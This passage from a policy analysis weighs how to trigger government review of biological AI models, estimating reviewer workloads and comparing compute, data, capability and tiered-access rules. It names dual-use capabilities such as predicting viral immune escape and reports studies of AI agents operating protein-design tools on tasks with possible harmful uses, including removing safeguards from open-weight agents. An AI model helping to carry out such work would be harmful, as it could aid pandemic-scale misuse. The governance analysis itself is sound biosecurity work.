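Two government bodies test AI models, mostly chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute said at the end of 2025 that it had tested more than 30 leading models in about two years, roughly 15 a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, had by then published results for only a handful, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both have probably tested more since, and some of their work is private. The models they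 have named are general-purpose language models. Neither body appears to have published a full evaluation of a biological AI model, so their totals are little help in estimating how long such an evaluation would take.

NIH's ordinary grant review is an example of how a large review system copes with too many applications. A lapse in federal funding in late 2025 left a backlog, so reviewers began to discuss fewer applications in their meetings. NIH has kept the change because application numbers are now at a record high. In most meetings, reviewers discuss 30–35% of applications, down from the usual 50% or so. Each application still gets written critiques from three people, but NIH has shortened the summaries.

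The system kept going by spending less time on each decision. That is tolerable for grants, where a mistake usually means a good project goes unfunded. In a safety review, a hurried reviewer might miss a dangerous model.

### How many reviewers would it take?

We can estimate the workload with two formulas. The first gives the number of files open at any one time:

open files = new files per year × fraction of a year each stays open

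This is known as Little's law in queueing theory. It gives a long-run average, provided that reviewers keep up with arrivals. The second formula gives the number of full-time reviewers:

reviewer posts = new files per year × hours per review ÷ hours per reviewer per year

The arrivals are the yearly estimates based on Epoch AI's database. The other inputs are assumptions:

- **Time open:** 90 days, the target in the July 2026 policy.
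- **Hours per reviewer:** 1,500 a year, after holidays, training and meetings.
- **Desk review:** 10 hours, for a specialist to read the paper and a questionnaire and have a colleague check the result.
- **Panel review:** 80 hours, for three experts to spend two days each on the file, plus 32 hours of staff work.
- **Tested review:** 500 hours, or about three people for a month, to run computer tests on the model and interpret them.

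| A rule that covered | New models a year | Open files | Posts for desk review | Posts for panel review | Posts for tested review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose biological models | 95 | 23 | 0.6 | 5 | 32 |
| Those and reusable protein models | 150 to 350 | 37 to 86 | 1 to 2.3 | 8 to 19 | 50 to 117 |
| All biological AI models | 830 | 205 | 5.5 | 44 | 277 |

The workload depends more on the depth of each review than on the breadth of the rule. The broadest rule would create about nine times as much work as the narrowest, while a tested review takes 50 times as much work as a desk review. Desk reviews of every biological model would take about as many people as panel reviews of the general-purpose ones alone.

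On these figures, the third premise is weak for a rule limited to general-purpose models. If a post costs $250,000 a year, five posts would cost about $1.3 million a year, which is small for a federal program. The premise is much stronger if the government wants to test every biological model. That would take 277 posts and about $69 million a year, and it would be hard to find that many people who understand both pathogens and machine learning.

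A part-time committee would struggle even with the narrowest rule. The federal government's existing advisory board on these questions has up to 25 voting members, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page. If each member gave 100 hours a year, the board could complete about 31 panel reviews, a third of the number needed for 95 models. The government would have to hire full-time staff or pay many more outside experts.

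Even a small staff shortage can cause long delays, because unfinished reviews accumulate. Suppose 95 models arrive each year and reviewers can finish 60. After three years, 105 models would be waiting, and a new one would wait about 21 months for a decision. By then, many developers would have moved on to a newer version. Applying the rule to models already in use would create a much larger backlog. Panel reviews of the 2,000 or so existing biological models would take one person 107 years, or a team of 20 more than five years.

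These figures leave out the work done at universities. If each of the 95 models also went before a local committee of five, and each member spent a day on it, that would add 3,800 hours a year, equivalent to two and a half posts. Each committee's workload would grow only slightly, but developers would also have their own paperwork to do. The Congressional Research Service reports a similar complaint from stakeholders in pathogen research, who say that existing rules may already be onerous and any new ones would cost institutions, funders or companies more.

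The hours per review are the weakest part of the calculation, because too few biological models have been reviewed to measure how long a review takes. The first review of an unfamiliar kind of model might take several times as long as the tenth. Reviewers who had already examined ESM-2 could probably review a similar protein language model in a day or two.

### How many harmless models for each dangerous one?

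Even with enough reviewers, the government might not want them to spend nearly all their time on harmless models. How much time they would waste depends on the *base rate*, the share of covered models that are dangerous. If a red rating counts as dangerous, the Global Risk Index suggests a base rate of 1.1%, about 7%, or 23%, depending on how many of the unscored tools would also have been rated red.

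Suppose a quick screen flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and only flagged models get a full review. Both percentages are invented. The table shows how many harmless models would get a full review for each dangerous one that did.

| Share of models that are dangerous | If every model gets a full review | If only flagged models do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 86 | 11 |
| 7% | 13 | 1.7 |
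| 23% | 3 | 0.4 |

The screen is eight times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a harmless one, so it reduces the number of harmless models per dangerous one by a factor of eight. But at the lowest rate, more than nine out of ten flagged models would still be harmless. Reviewers who clear many models in a row may start to assume the next one is harmless too.

At the 1.1% rate, the screen would also reduce full reviews under the general-purpose rule from 95 a year to about 10, but one dangerous model in five would not get a full review. With about one dangerous model a year, the screen would miss one roughly every five years. If the rule covered all 830 biological models, the screen would miss about two a year.

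Whether this is acceptable depends on what a missed model could do. If it would only save a skilled attacker some time, the screen is probably worth using. If it could make a pandemic much easier to start, examining 86 harmless models to find it might be worthwhile. At 80 hours each, those reviews would take fewer than five reviewers a year.

### Could software do the screening?

One reply to the third premise is that computers could do much of this work. Developers already use some of the tests to compare their models. In ProteinGym, for example, a model scores many altered versions of a protein without seeing the laboratory measurements, and a program calculates the correlation between the model's ranking and the laboratory's. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means that the model's ranking is no better than chance. Once the test is set up, running it takes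 almost no human time.

ProteinGym includes viral proteins, so a regulator could check a model's score on those alone. A high score would suggest that the model has learned which mutations a viral protein can tolerate, which might help someone trying to alter a virus. A low score would be some reassurance, but only about the model as released, because others could fine-tune it on viral data, as they did with Evo. For an open-weight model, a better test would be to fine-tune it on a fixed set of viral sequences and then score it again. That would still be automatic but would use more computing power.

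The benchmark can score a model that ranks mutations, such as ESM-2, but not RFdiffusion, which produces a protein backbone without an amino acid sequence. Its experiments measure properties such as stability, binding or growth in laboratory cells, not whether a virus would spread between people.

A test suite designed for safety could also use hidden data to test for capabilities of concern, such as predicting which mutations help a virus evade immunity, and compare each model with tools already public. The lack of a common format for biological models is probably less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, now that coding agents can write the software to connect them. It is harder to decide what the suite should contain and who may see it. Public tests could help an attacker, and developers could tune their models to pass them.

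RAND is planning a different kind of automation, which would assess models from their technical descriptions instead of running them. Its Risk Index Observatory would eventually search the web for new biological tools in near-real time. A specialised language model would then make preliminary risk assessments and suggest which tools experts should look at first. The public would see summaries, while trusted government users would also get the detailed assessments.

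This approach could cover every published biological model, including those that no benchmark can score. It would also be quick, since 830 papers a year is not much for a language model to read. But its accuracy would depend on the descriptions, and developers often leave out important details, such as whether they have released the weights. A developer who wanted to avoid review could also describe a model vaguely. RAND calls the process "semi-automated" because experts would still review the tools it picked out.

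Automated screening could greatly reduce the number of staff needed. Suppose a person spends an hour checking each automated result, and the screen performs as in the invented example, with 1.1% of models dangerous. The general-purpose rule would then need about 0.6 of a post for panel reviews instead of five, and a rule covering all biological models would need between five and six instead of 44. With a screen this good, reviewers could handle even the broadest rule, so the third premise would be false.

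There is no strong evidence yet that any screen is this good. To measure what share of dangerous models a screen catches, its designers need models already known to be dangerous, and the index has only 13 red-rated tools. Even if a screen flagged all 13, its true detection rate could be well below 100%. A screen that catches 79% of dangerous models would flag all 13 by luck about one time in 20. The 13 also reflect what experts worried about when they compiled the index, so a screen tuned to them might miss a new kind of danger.

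Reviewers could check for this by fully reviewing a random sample of the models that passed the screen, much as the July 2026 policy lets the independent body audit negative attestations. But if dangerous models are rare, a small sample would usually miss them. Suppose the screen passes 740 models a year, including two dangerous ones. A sample of 50 would have only about a 13% chance of including at least one of them, and would require nearly three more posts at 80 hours a review.

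Experts would also have to interpret each flag. If a program flags a model for predicting immune escape better than others do, for example, they would have to judge whether that would help an attacker who can already use EVEscape, and whether vaccine designers need it more.

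## Would adding a compute, data or capability test fix the rule?

A common reply to the overbreadth objection is to add a test more closely tied to danger than breadth is, so that the rule sends reviewers fewer harmless models. The test could be based on the computing power used to train a model, the data it learned from, or what it can do.

If a model needs review only when it is broad and also meets a second test, the second test can only shorten the list of models to review, and narrow models stay off it however dangerous they are. If meeting either test is enough, the second test can only lengthen the list. In December 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed dropping breadth altogether and reviewing any model that met one of three conditions, on developers' claims, training data or compute. The center warned that the most harmful biological models might be small ones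 with particularly worrying abilities, rather than the leading models. A rule that required breadth could miss those small models.

### Compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the planned model size and amount of data. A regulator who asks for that figure doesn't have to run a hazardous test or argue about what counts as a task. For chatbots, compute is also a fairly good guide to ability.

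Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In August 2024 Bloomfield and colleagues suggested 10^26 as an example threshold for models trained on very large amounts of biological data. That December the Johns Hopkins center recommended 10^23 and said officials should revisit the number regularly, because better chips and algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

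The largest biological models fall between the two thresholds, which are a factor of 1,000 apart. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* gives known training compute figures from about 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, would therefore cover no model built specifically for biology, although it could cover a large chatbot trained on enough biological data.

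It is harder to count the models above 10^23. Early in 2024 Epoch AI found one, xTrimoPGLM-100B. Later that year Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, listed three: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. Galactica is doubtful, because it learned mostly from text and the order's lower line applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequences. The largest Evo 2 model has since joined them, by the usual rule of thumb:

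6 × (4 × 10^10 parameters) × (9 × 10^12 letters of DNA) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

AlphaFold 3 is also above the threshold, at 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Rivera's 2025 white paper for EBRC, *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*. That makes at least four models above it, not counting Galactica.

The true number is probably higher, because most developers don't publish how much compute they used. An earlier Epoch AI dataset had compute estimates for only 163 of its 361 biological models. At the start of 2024, more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the 10^23 line. The compute behind the leading protein language models has grown about 3.7 times a year since 2021, and at that pace a developer's new models would use ten times as much compute in less than two years. One or two dozen models above 10^23 would not be surprising by now, but nobody appears to have published a count.

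Even two dozen models is a small group compared with the 133 or so general-purpose biological models in Epoch AI's database. The compute test would therefore give reviewers less work, but it is much less clear that it would leave them with the right models.

Rivera's main example compares AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, with RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. Rivera thinks design could create more hazards than prediction. But training RFdiffusion took 2.14 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a six-hundredth of what AlphaFold 3 took. To cover RFdiffusion, a regulator would have to lower the compute threshold by a factor of almost 500. The threshold would then also cover ProtBERT and the largest ESM-2, which each used at least 10^22 FLOP, and an unknown number of other models.

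Small models can also perform well. Rivera notes that GEMME, a lightweight program with a handful of simple parameters, ranked tenth among the 72 models with results on one part of the ProteinGym benchmark. It predicted the effects of mutations better than some much larger protein language models.

The comparison between AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion has two weaknesses. Rivera infers that RFdiffusion is more hazardous from its purpose, and cites no test showing that it is. The order also might not have covered AlphaFold 3, because that model learned from molecular structures as well as sequences. Still, a reviewer who knew only the two compute figures couldn't tell that one model designs proteins and the other doesn't.

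Adding a compute test to a breadth trigger would be partly redundant, because broader models tend to use more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the leading protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the leading specialised protein models, so a compute threshold tends to catch general models first. Among the models laboratories use every day, a rule that required both breadth and at least 10^23 FLOP would still cover the largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 but exempt all versions of ESM-2. That would please most of the objectors. But the rule would also miss every small specialised tool, and there is little evidence that size separates dangerous broad models from harmless ones. Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on the quantity and quality of data than on compute, and that this may be even more true of abilities relevant to misuse.

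The word "primarily" leaves another gap. Epoch AI notes that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is typically trained on around ten trillion tokens. The roughly seven billion known protein sequences, at about 300 amino acids each, would supply about two trillion tokens. A developer could train on all of them, stay below the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and avoid the biological threshold because four fifths of the data was something else.

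The Johns Hopkins center had a practical reason for using the lower threshold. It wrote that the largest models near that threshold could all generate proteins or genomes, so evaluators could test them all on how well they predict the effects of mutations on viral proteins. If Rivera's figure is right, AlphaFold 3 is an exception, because it predicts structures for sequences that the user supplies.

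### Sensitive data

Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a data test in 2024 alongside their compute threshold. It would cover models below that threshold if they were trained on "especially sensitive biological data" that is not widely accessible, such as new measurements linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread.

There is better evidence linking dangerous ability to training data than to compute. ESM3's developers trained one version without certain viral and other potentially worrying proteins, and compared it with a version trained on the full dataset. The filtered version was clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins and about as good at other tasks. Similarly, Evo 2 did poorly on viruses that infect humans until outside researchers trained it on some.

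*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a scale of five "Biosecurity Data Levels", based on what a model could be expected to learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of use |
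| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals reach new hosts, survive outside them or escape detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses could become worse than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

The proposal controls who can obtain data, not which models need review. To make it a trigger, a regulator would have to pick a level and review every model trained on data at that level or above. The number of models reviewed would depend almost entirely on the level chosen.

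A trigger at level 1 would be far too broad. It would catch most of the ordinary protein models that a breadth trigger would catch, and many narrow ones too, because common training sources contain viral proteins. About 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a standard protein database, are viral, or roughly five million sequences, and ESM-2 was trained on a collection derived from UniProtKB. The Protein Data Bank, the source that Epoch AI found most often in developers' training sets, also contains viral proteins, and AlphaFold 2 was trained on it. Yet the trigger would spare Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, two of the broadest models, because their developers removed most of the relevant viral data.

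Level 3 would cover far fewer models, though nobody has counted them. As a rough guide, 38 models, just under 4% of those whose training data Epoch AI could identify, used the GISAID archive of influenza and coronavirus sequences. But most models trained on sequences alone would belong at level 1, and level 3 is mainly for data that also record what a virus does. The number at level 3 could be well below 38, or somewhat higher if many developers use laboratory measurements from other sources.

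The proposal covers only newly created data, so a trigger copied from it would apply to almost no models at first. Any model trained only on already public data would be exempt. The trigger would become more useful as laboratories produced new measurements, but it could not undo the release of the old ones.

Unlike the compute test, the data test handles fine-tuning well. When outsiders trained the first Evo on human viruses, they used very little extra compute, but their purpose was to add the sensitive data. A rule based on data would cover the few people who fine-tune a model on pathogen data and exempt the thousands who use enzyme data. It would also give developers a reason to leave pathogen data out, which did little harm in ESM3's case. Rivera is more cautious about excluding data. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on whatever its developer removed, and experts interviewed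 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned that filtering can hurt a model's general performance where data are already scarce.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues say their main assumption is that a model needs measurements of what viruses do before it can predict traits such as transmissibility. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and reproduce. If large models can learn enough from sequences, the levels would need revising. The scale also covers only viruses, so a model trained on toxins or bacterial pathogens would count as level 0.

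Many of the models that a level 3 trigger would catch are harmless or useful, including those that help vaccine designers anticipate how a virus could escape immunity. The proposal would lift its restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious ongoing outbreak, when public health agencies most need to share data. A review trigger would need a similar exception, or developers would have to wait for clearance during an epidemic.

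Data is easier to check than compute because developers publish more about it. Epoch AI could identify training data for 84% of the models it studied but had compute estimates for only a small subset. Confirming that a developer excluded particular data is harder, and the Johns Hopkins center asked the AI Safety Institute to develop tools for detecting sensitive data in a training set.

The wording is also a problem. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues criticise older research rules for making scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated", then use the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. They would have an independent Pathogen Data Board turn the levels into objective rules that name particular virus families, types of experiment and quantities of data. Researchers would get a guaranteed timeline for decisions and a right of appeal. Until the board writes those rules, developers would have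 to guess which level their data belong in.

### Capabilities

Of the three tests, a capability test is the most closely tied to danger, because it depends on what a model can do. But a list of capabilities can also be overbroad. The Johns Hopkins center gave examples that experts had agreed were especially worrying, including designing virus subtypes that evade immunity and giving a pathogen traits that help it spread between species. Its list also included "modelling how diseases spread using pathogen genomic data", which many public health laboratories do every week.

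Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, built their list of abilities from the categories that governments had long used to identify risky laboratory research. They preferred abilities to named pathogens because pathogen lists, though easy to follow, go out of date, and because biologists can now move a single trait from one organism to another. The paper recommends using "a scalpel rather than an ax" and starting with abilities that could help to cause a pandemic. Only one of its examples, generating viral types that evade immunity, had been fully achieved and validated when it was written. A trigger based on the list would therefore have caught few models at first, and more as abilities improved.

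The easiest way to apply a capability trigger is to rely on what developers claim, as the Johns Hopkins center proposed. An official can read a paper in an hour, and academics can't easily keep quiet about what their models do, because they need to report good results to get published. The center observed that in many cases the worrying ability is the one the developer set out to build. A developer who advertises a model as predicting viral escape for vaccine design has already declared the relevant ability. A trigger based on such claims would catch a narrow tool like EVEscape, which a count of tasks would miss.

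There is no published count of models by claimed capability. Pannu told a House subcommittee on 17 December 2025 that developers and outside researchers had reported current models forecasting how pathogens evolve, designing new viral shells and creating genomes for viruses that infect bacteria (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, 2025). At least a handful of models would therefore meet a capability test. Many of them would be harmless in practice, since viral shells are a standard tool of gene therapy and viruses that infect bacteria can be used as medicines.

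Pannu asked Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) define the capabilities of concern for "the narrow subset of biological AI models that pose societal risks". CAISI would get enough staff to revise its definition at least every six months. It would also develop ways to test models before developers build them and before they release them, and the results would determine the precautions. For example, the developer of a model that could design many kinds of working viruses might have to keep the code and weights private.

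The phrase "narrow subset" is more a goal than a definition. Pannu acknowledged that experts have no shared understanding of which capabilities matter most or how to test for them, and the proposal would leave those questions to an agency. That may be sensible, because an agency could update a list of capabilities every six months, while Congress would find it hard to amend a statute that often. But an agency with that discretion could also define the subset broadly, so the objectors would have to trust its judgement or persuade Congress to limit it.

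Rivera proposed something similar for research funding. The White House science office would write a "narrow, fit-for-purpose definition of in silico pathogen research", meaning computational work on pathogens. Federally funded projects that met it would need a review before the award, a plan for reducing risks, and an evaluation before the model's release. Private developers of models that might have a capability of concern would report to the Commerce Department and submit to testing by CAISI. Rivera wanted to add the definition to the government's 2024 policy on dual-use research. The July 2026 policy that replaced it leaves most purely computational work outside its restrictions.

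### Testing a model to find out whether it needs testing

If a rule sends a model to review because it has a dangerous ability, someone has to know about the ability before the review begins. For some models, the developer's paper is enough to show it. For the rest, only a test would show it, so the government has to test every model or find another way to choose which models to review.

Testing every model would bring back the workload problem, and it could be dangerous. Halstead explains that chatbot evaluators mostly check whether a chatbot will pass on harmful information that experts already have. To test a biological model the same way, an evaluator might have to use it to design something new and harmful, then make the design in a laboratory to see whether it works. The Johns Hopkins center advised against trying to elicit a dangerous ability directly and preferred substitutes, such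 as testing whether a model's designs help a harmless microbe spread.

Experts also disagree about what the tests should measure. Rivera wants evaluations that show whether a model would help a non-expert design something hazardous. These would be modelled on uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model. The Johns Hopkins center thinks such studies are a poor fit for biological models used on their own, because it mainly fears that these models will let experts create something worse than anyone could before. A model could pass a test for one of these risks and fail a test for the other, so a regulator who wrote "capability of concern" into a rule would have to choose between the tests or use both.

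One way around the problem is for the center to review written evidence about models first and use it to decide which ones to test. Halstead suggests that governments list dangerous capabilities and then search the published literature for signs that existing models have them. This takes few resources and creates no new hazards, but it happens after release, when nobody can recall open weights. A review of written evidence before release depends on what the developer chooses to write down.

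Reviewers could instead assess a model before it is built. The center described a system in which an institution's committee and the funding agency would assess a proposed model on its "reasonably anticipated capabilities". They could then stop a risky project before anyone spent money on training. But their forecast would be least reliable for foundation models, whose developers often can't predict what the model will be good at.

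A regulator could also require developers to test every model of a certain type. The center recommended a viral-protein evaluation for protein design models, genomic foundation models and any other model that can generate sequences or structures. No one would have to predict which models were dangerous. But this group includes RFdiffusion, ProteinMPNN and many other models in protein engineering, one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's database. If belonging to the group triggered full review, the rule would cover more models than a breadth trigger would. Requiring the test is reasonable only if it is automatic and costs developers almost nothing.

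### The best case for keeping breadth

A defender of the breadth trigger can argue that each of these tests, unlike breadth, requires someone to have guessed correctly where the danger lies. The defender could point to three ways that guess might fail.

Developers can avoid a narrow test by stopping training just below a compute threshold, mixing in enough text that the data are no longer "primarily" biological, or describing a model of viral escape as a general tool for studying mutations. Most would have no bad motive, since a small laboratory facing months of paperwork would naturally choose the description that avoids it.

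Abilities can also appear after release, as they did when researchers retrained RoseTTAFold, a structure predictor, to make the protein designer RFdiffusion. A capability test of RoseTTAFold would have been accurate only until then. If a model's weights are open, reviewers may not get another chance to examine it. A defender of the rule would say that reviewers should examine widely adaptable models first.

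The newest argument concerns AI agents, which are chatbots that can run software and carry out a series of steps. A narrow model may look harmless alone, but an agent can use it together with several others. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading language models on the stages of a protein design project with possible harmful uses, including work with ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold 3. Seven refused every task. The best of the other eight did better than a group of 11 human specialists at planning the work and judging the finished designs, and about as well at running the design software, but were inconsistent at working out a strategy. Only one model succeeded at every stage at least once, and multiplying its success rates gives about a 3% chance of completing the whole sequence unaided. Newer agents have replaced those tested, so that figure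 is probably too low for current systems.

RAND researchers Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, that agents may make these tools easier for non-experts to use. The seven agents they tested were good at naming the right tool for a given function but less good when the question described a realistic project. The agents could run both EVEscape, which is narrow, and ESM3, which is broad, but they often failed because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail didn't consistently help. The closed models, which users can reach only through their developers, often refused tasks that involved viruses.

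If a person with little training can use an agent to connect several specialised programs, reviewing each program for its own dangerous abilities will miss what the programs can do together. The Johns Hopkins center made this point in 2024, when it asked for evaluations that consider a model alongside other AI systems.

### Why breadth doesn't solve these problems

The evidence about agents does little to support a breadth trigger. A rule that covered biological models that perform many tasks would probably exempt both ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold 3. In these studies the breadth came from the agent, which is a general-purpose chatbot, and most leading chatbots are already tested for biological risk. Testing agents with biological tools attached would make more sense. The refusals suggest that safeguards on the agent can prevent some misuse, although people can remove them from open-weight agents.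 In Cai and colleagues' study, the open-weight agents did worse than the best closed ones on most tasks, but that gap may not last.

Developers can avoid a breadth trigger by splitting a model up or describing it differently. Relabelling is no easier under a compute, data or capability test. Compute and data at least leave records that an inspector could ask to see, such as bills for computing time and download logs, while there is no comparable record of how many tasks a model performs.

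Changes made to a model after release are the hardest point to answer. A breadth trigger covers them only if it counts what others could adapt the model to do, but then it covers ESM-2 and AlphaFold 2 again and the full overbreadth objection returns. A data test can cover these changes directly by requiring whoever adds the pathogen data to get a review. But this only works on people who obey the rule. Someone planning an attack would ignore it, and would already have the weights.

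This leaves a case for reviewing adaptable models before their developers release the weights, even if the models have no worrying ability yet. A rule could cover that case by applying to general-purpose biological models only when the developer intends to publish the weights. If 23% of the 133 models in Epoch AI's database have open weights, the same share as for all models, the rule would have covered about 31 of them, or 22 a year. If the share is as high as the 58% of models that have public code for running them, the rule would have covered about 54 a year. Most of these models would still be harmless. Developers might respond by keeping their weights private, but Rivera expects this to be too expensive for most academic groups because they would have to build and run a service for users.

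Apart from that case, breadth adds little to the narrower tests. Requiring breadth as well would exempt dangerous specialised tools from review, and accepting it as an alternative would bring back most of the harmless models that the other tests had removed. None of the narrower tests is good enough alone, but the ones based on data and developers' claims can catch small models and take little effort to apply. These two fail in different ways, so a rule that used both would miss less than a rule that used only one.

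The table compares the main options. "Dangerous" here means able to add substantially to what a malicious person could already do. Few of the models have had tests that would show whether they meet that definition.

| Trigger | Models caught | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone | About 95 new biological models a year | Probably most of those caught | Specialised tools, whatever they can do | Moderate: people disagree about what counts as a task |
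| Breadth plus open weights | Roughly 22 to 54 a year | Probably most of those caught | Specialised tools, and closed models | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Compute above 10^26 FLOP | No biology-specific models so far | None | All biology-specific ones | Easy if developers must report it |
| Compute above 10^23 FLOP | At least four in total, perhaps one or two dozen | Unknown | Small models, and large ones trained mostly on other data | Easy if developers must report it |
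| Any viral data (level 1 and above) | Probably well over 100 of those in Epoch AI's database | Nearly all of those caught, including ordinary protein models | Models of toxins or bacteria, and filtered models that someone later retrains in secret | Fairly easy, but hard to prove that data were left out |
| Data on how human viruses behave (level 3 and above) | Not counted, probably a few dozen at most | Many vaccine and disease-tracking models | Models that learn enough from sequences alone, and models of toxins or bacteria | Moderate until someone writes detailed rules |
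| Developers' claims of a listed capability | Not counted, at least a handful | Many vaccine, gene therapy and disease-tracking models | Models whose developers didn't notice or mention the ability | Easy: an official reads the paper |
| Tests for a listed capability | Unknown until someone runs the tests | Few, if the tests are good | Models with abilities that are not on the list or appear after release | Hard, and sometimes hazardous |

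## Can light first steps and exemptions make a broad rule workable?

The other main reply to the overbreadth objection is that a broad rule will cover many harmless models, but the burden on each can be kept small. A rule's total burden is the number of models it covers multiplied by the average burden on each. Tests based on compute, data and capability reduce the number of models covered. A light first step reduces the average burden, because most developers would answer a few questions and then carry on with their work.

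### 150 models on a ladder

Suppose a rule covers 150 new models a year, the lower estimate for general-purpose biological models plus easily reusable protein models. The rule sets out five duties, each heavier than the last, and most developers face only the first one or two. All percentages and hours in the table are assumptions. The reviewer hours for triage and full review match those for desk and panel reviews in the earlier staffing estimates.

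| Step | What happens | Models that reach it | Assumed share that leave here | Assumed reviewer hours per model | Assumed developer hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer files a one-page form | 150 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| Self-assessment | The developer fills in a standard questionnaire about misuse | 75 | 60% | 1 | 10 |
| Expert triage | A specialist reads the paper and the questionnaire | 30 | 67% | 10 | 10 |
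| Full review | A panel examines the model | 10 | 70% | 80 | 100 |
| Access limits | The developer restricts who can use the model, and the regulator checks once a year | 3 | None | 40 a year | Depends on the method |

Reviewers would spend about 1,330 hours a year in total, slightly less than one full-time post, compared with eight posts if panels reviewed all 150 models. Developers together would spend about 2,200 hours before any access limits, compared with 15,000 if they all had to prepare for a full review.

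Waiting times would fall too. If a notice clears a model at once, self-assessment takes two weeks, triage another 30 days and full review another 90, the average wait is 19 days, and half the developers don't wait at all.

The result depends on developers being willing to leave the process early. If they were nervous, and only 20% stopped at the notice and 30% at the self-assessment, 84 models would reach triage and 28 would reach full review. The work would take about 2.4 posts, still less than a third of the eight.

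Mistakes are a bigger problem than staffing. Suppose each of the first three steps correctly passes 90% of dangerous models up to the next. Only 73% would then reach full review (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73). If 1.1% of models are dangerous, the lowest rate consistent with the Global Risk Index, the steps would miss about one every two years. At 7%, they would miss nearly three a year. At 23%, about 25 dangerous models a year would reach full review, and a regulator who had planned for ten would have to add staff or turn some away. Each extra step saves work but gives developers or reviewers another chance to miss a dangerous model.

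Whether this works depends largely on what developers must state in the notice. They could be required to say whether they trained the model on measurements of how pathogens behave, and whether they claim it has any ability on a published list. These are the data and capability tests again, now used to exempt models from review rather than to select them for it. Under a narrow trigger, a developer who thinks the rule doesn't apply files nothing, whereas a notice puts the developer's answer on record, where somebody can check it.

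### Designs from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, RAND and the EU

The most detailed set of tiers for biological models is a voluntary one, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in January 2026. It sorts models into four risk levels and lets more people use a model if it stays on the developer's servers than if they can download it.

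| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A foundation model trained on diverse protein or DNA sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
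| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new data on variants | The same, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same, if they have a reason to use it |

A broad model with no other worrying feature would go in level 2, the second-lowest. Breadth, new experimental data, or an ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature can each push a model higher. Evo 2 is a hard case. It no longer fits the level 2 example because scientists have already used it to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

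At level 2, the developer or host would check an email address or phone number automatically and confirm that the user belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest. Level 3 adds a call or an identity document, and evidence that the user is part of the scientific community. Level 4 also requires verifying the project, for instance by looking at grant documents or contacting a colleague.

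Many of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought the level 2 check would reduce risk without much trouble for users. It may be more trouble for users of the most popular models. Many of ESM-2's downloads probably come from programs that fetch it automatically, and if a similar new model required registration, somebody would have to add a login to each program that fetched it. The licence would also let users share the model only with other identifiable users, so a group that fine-tuned it could not post its own version for anyone to download. One decision about a base model could therefore affect dozens of derivatives.

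RAND's planned calculator would fit the self-assessment step. It would estimate a model's risk and point developers to voluntary safeguards, which could help a group with no biosecurity expert. But if a regulator used the score to decide who needs review, developers could change their answers until the score fell. To catch this, the regulator would have to collect the answers as well as the score, and check some of the answers against the model's published paper.

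The EU's AI Act has two levels of duty. The lower level is mostly paperwork on documentation, copyright and training content. In the upper level, for models with systemic risk, providers must also run safety tests that include trying to make the model misbehave, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper level if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, about ten times Hopkins's figure for the largest ESM3 model. The Commission can also decide to move a smaller model up.

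A light first step helps reviewers only if it collects the facts they need to decide which models need further review. Even if ESM3 counted as general-purpose, it would probably start in the lower level, where developers don't have to assess how someone could misuse their model. They must describe the training data in technical documentation, which the AI Office can ask to see. But developers of open-source models at this level don't have to keep that documentation, so the office would know least about the models it couldn't recall after release.

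### Recombinant DNA: from broad rules to exemptions

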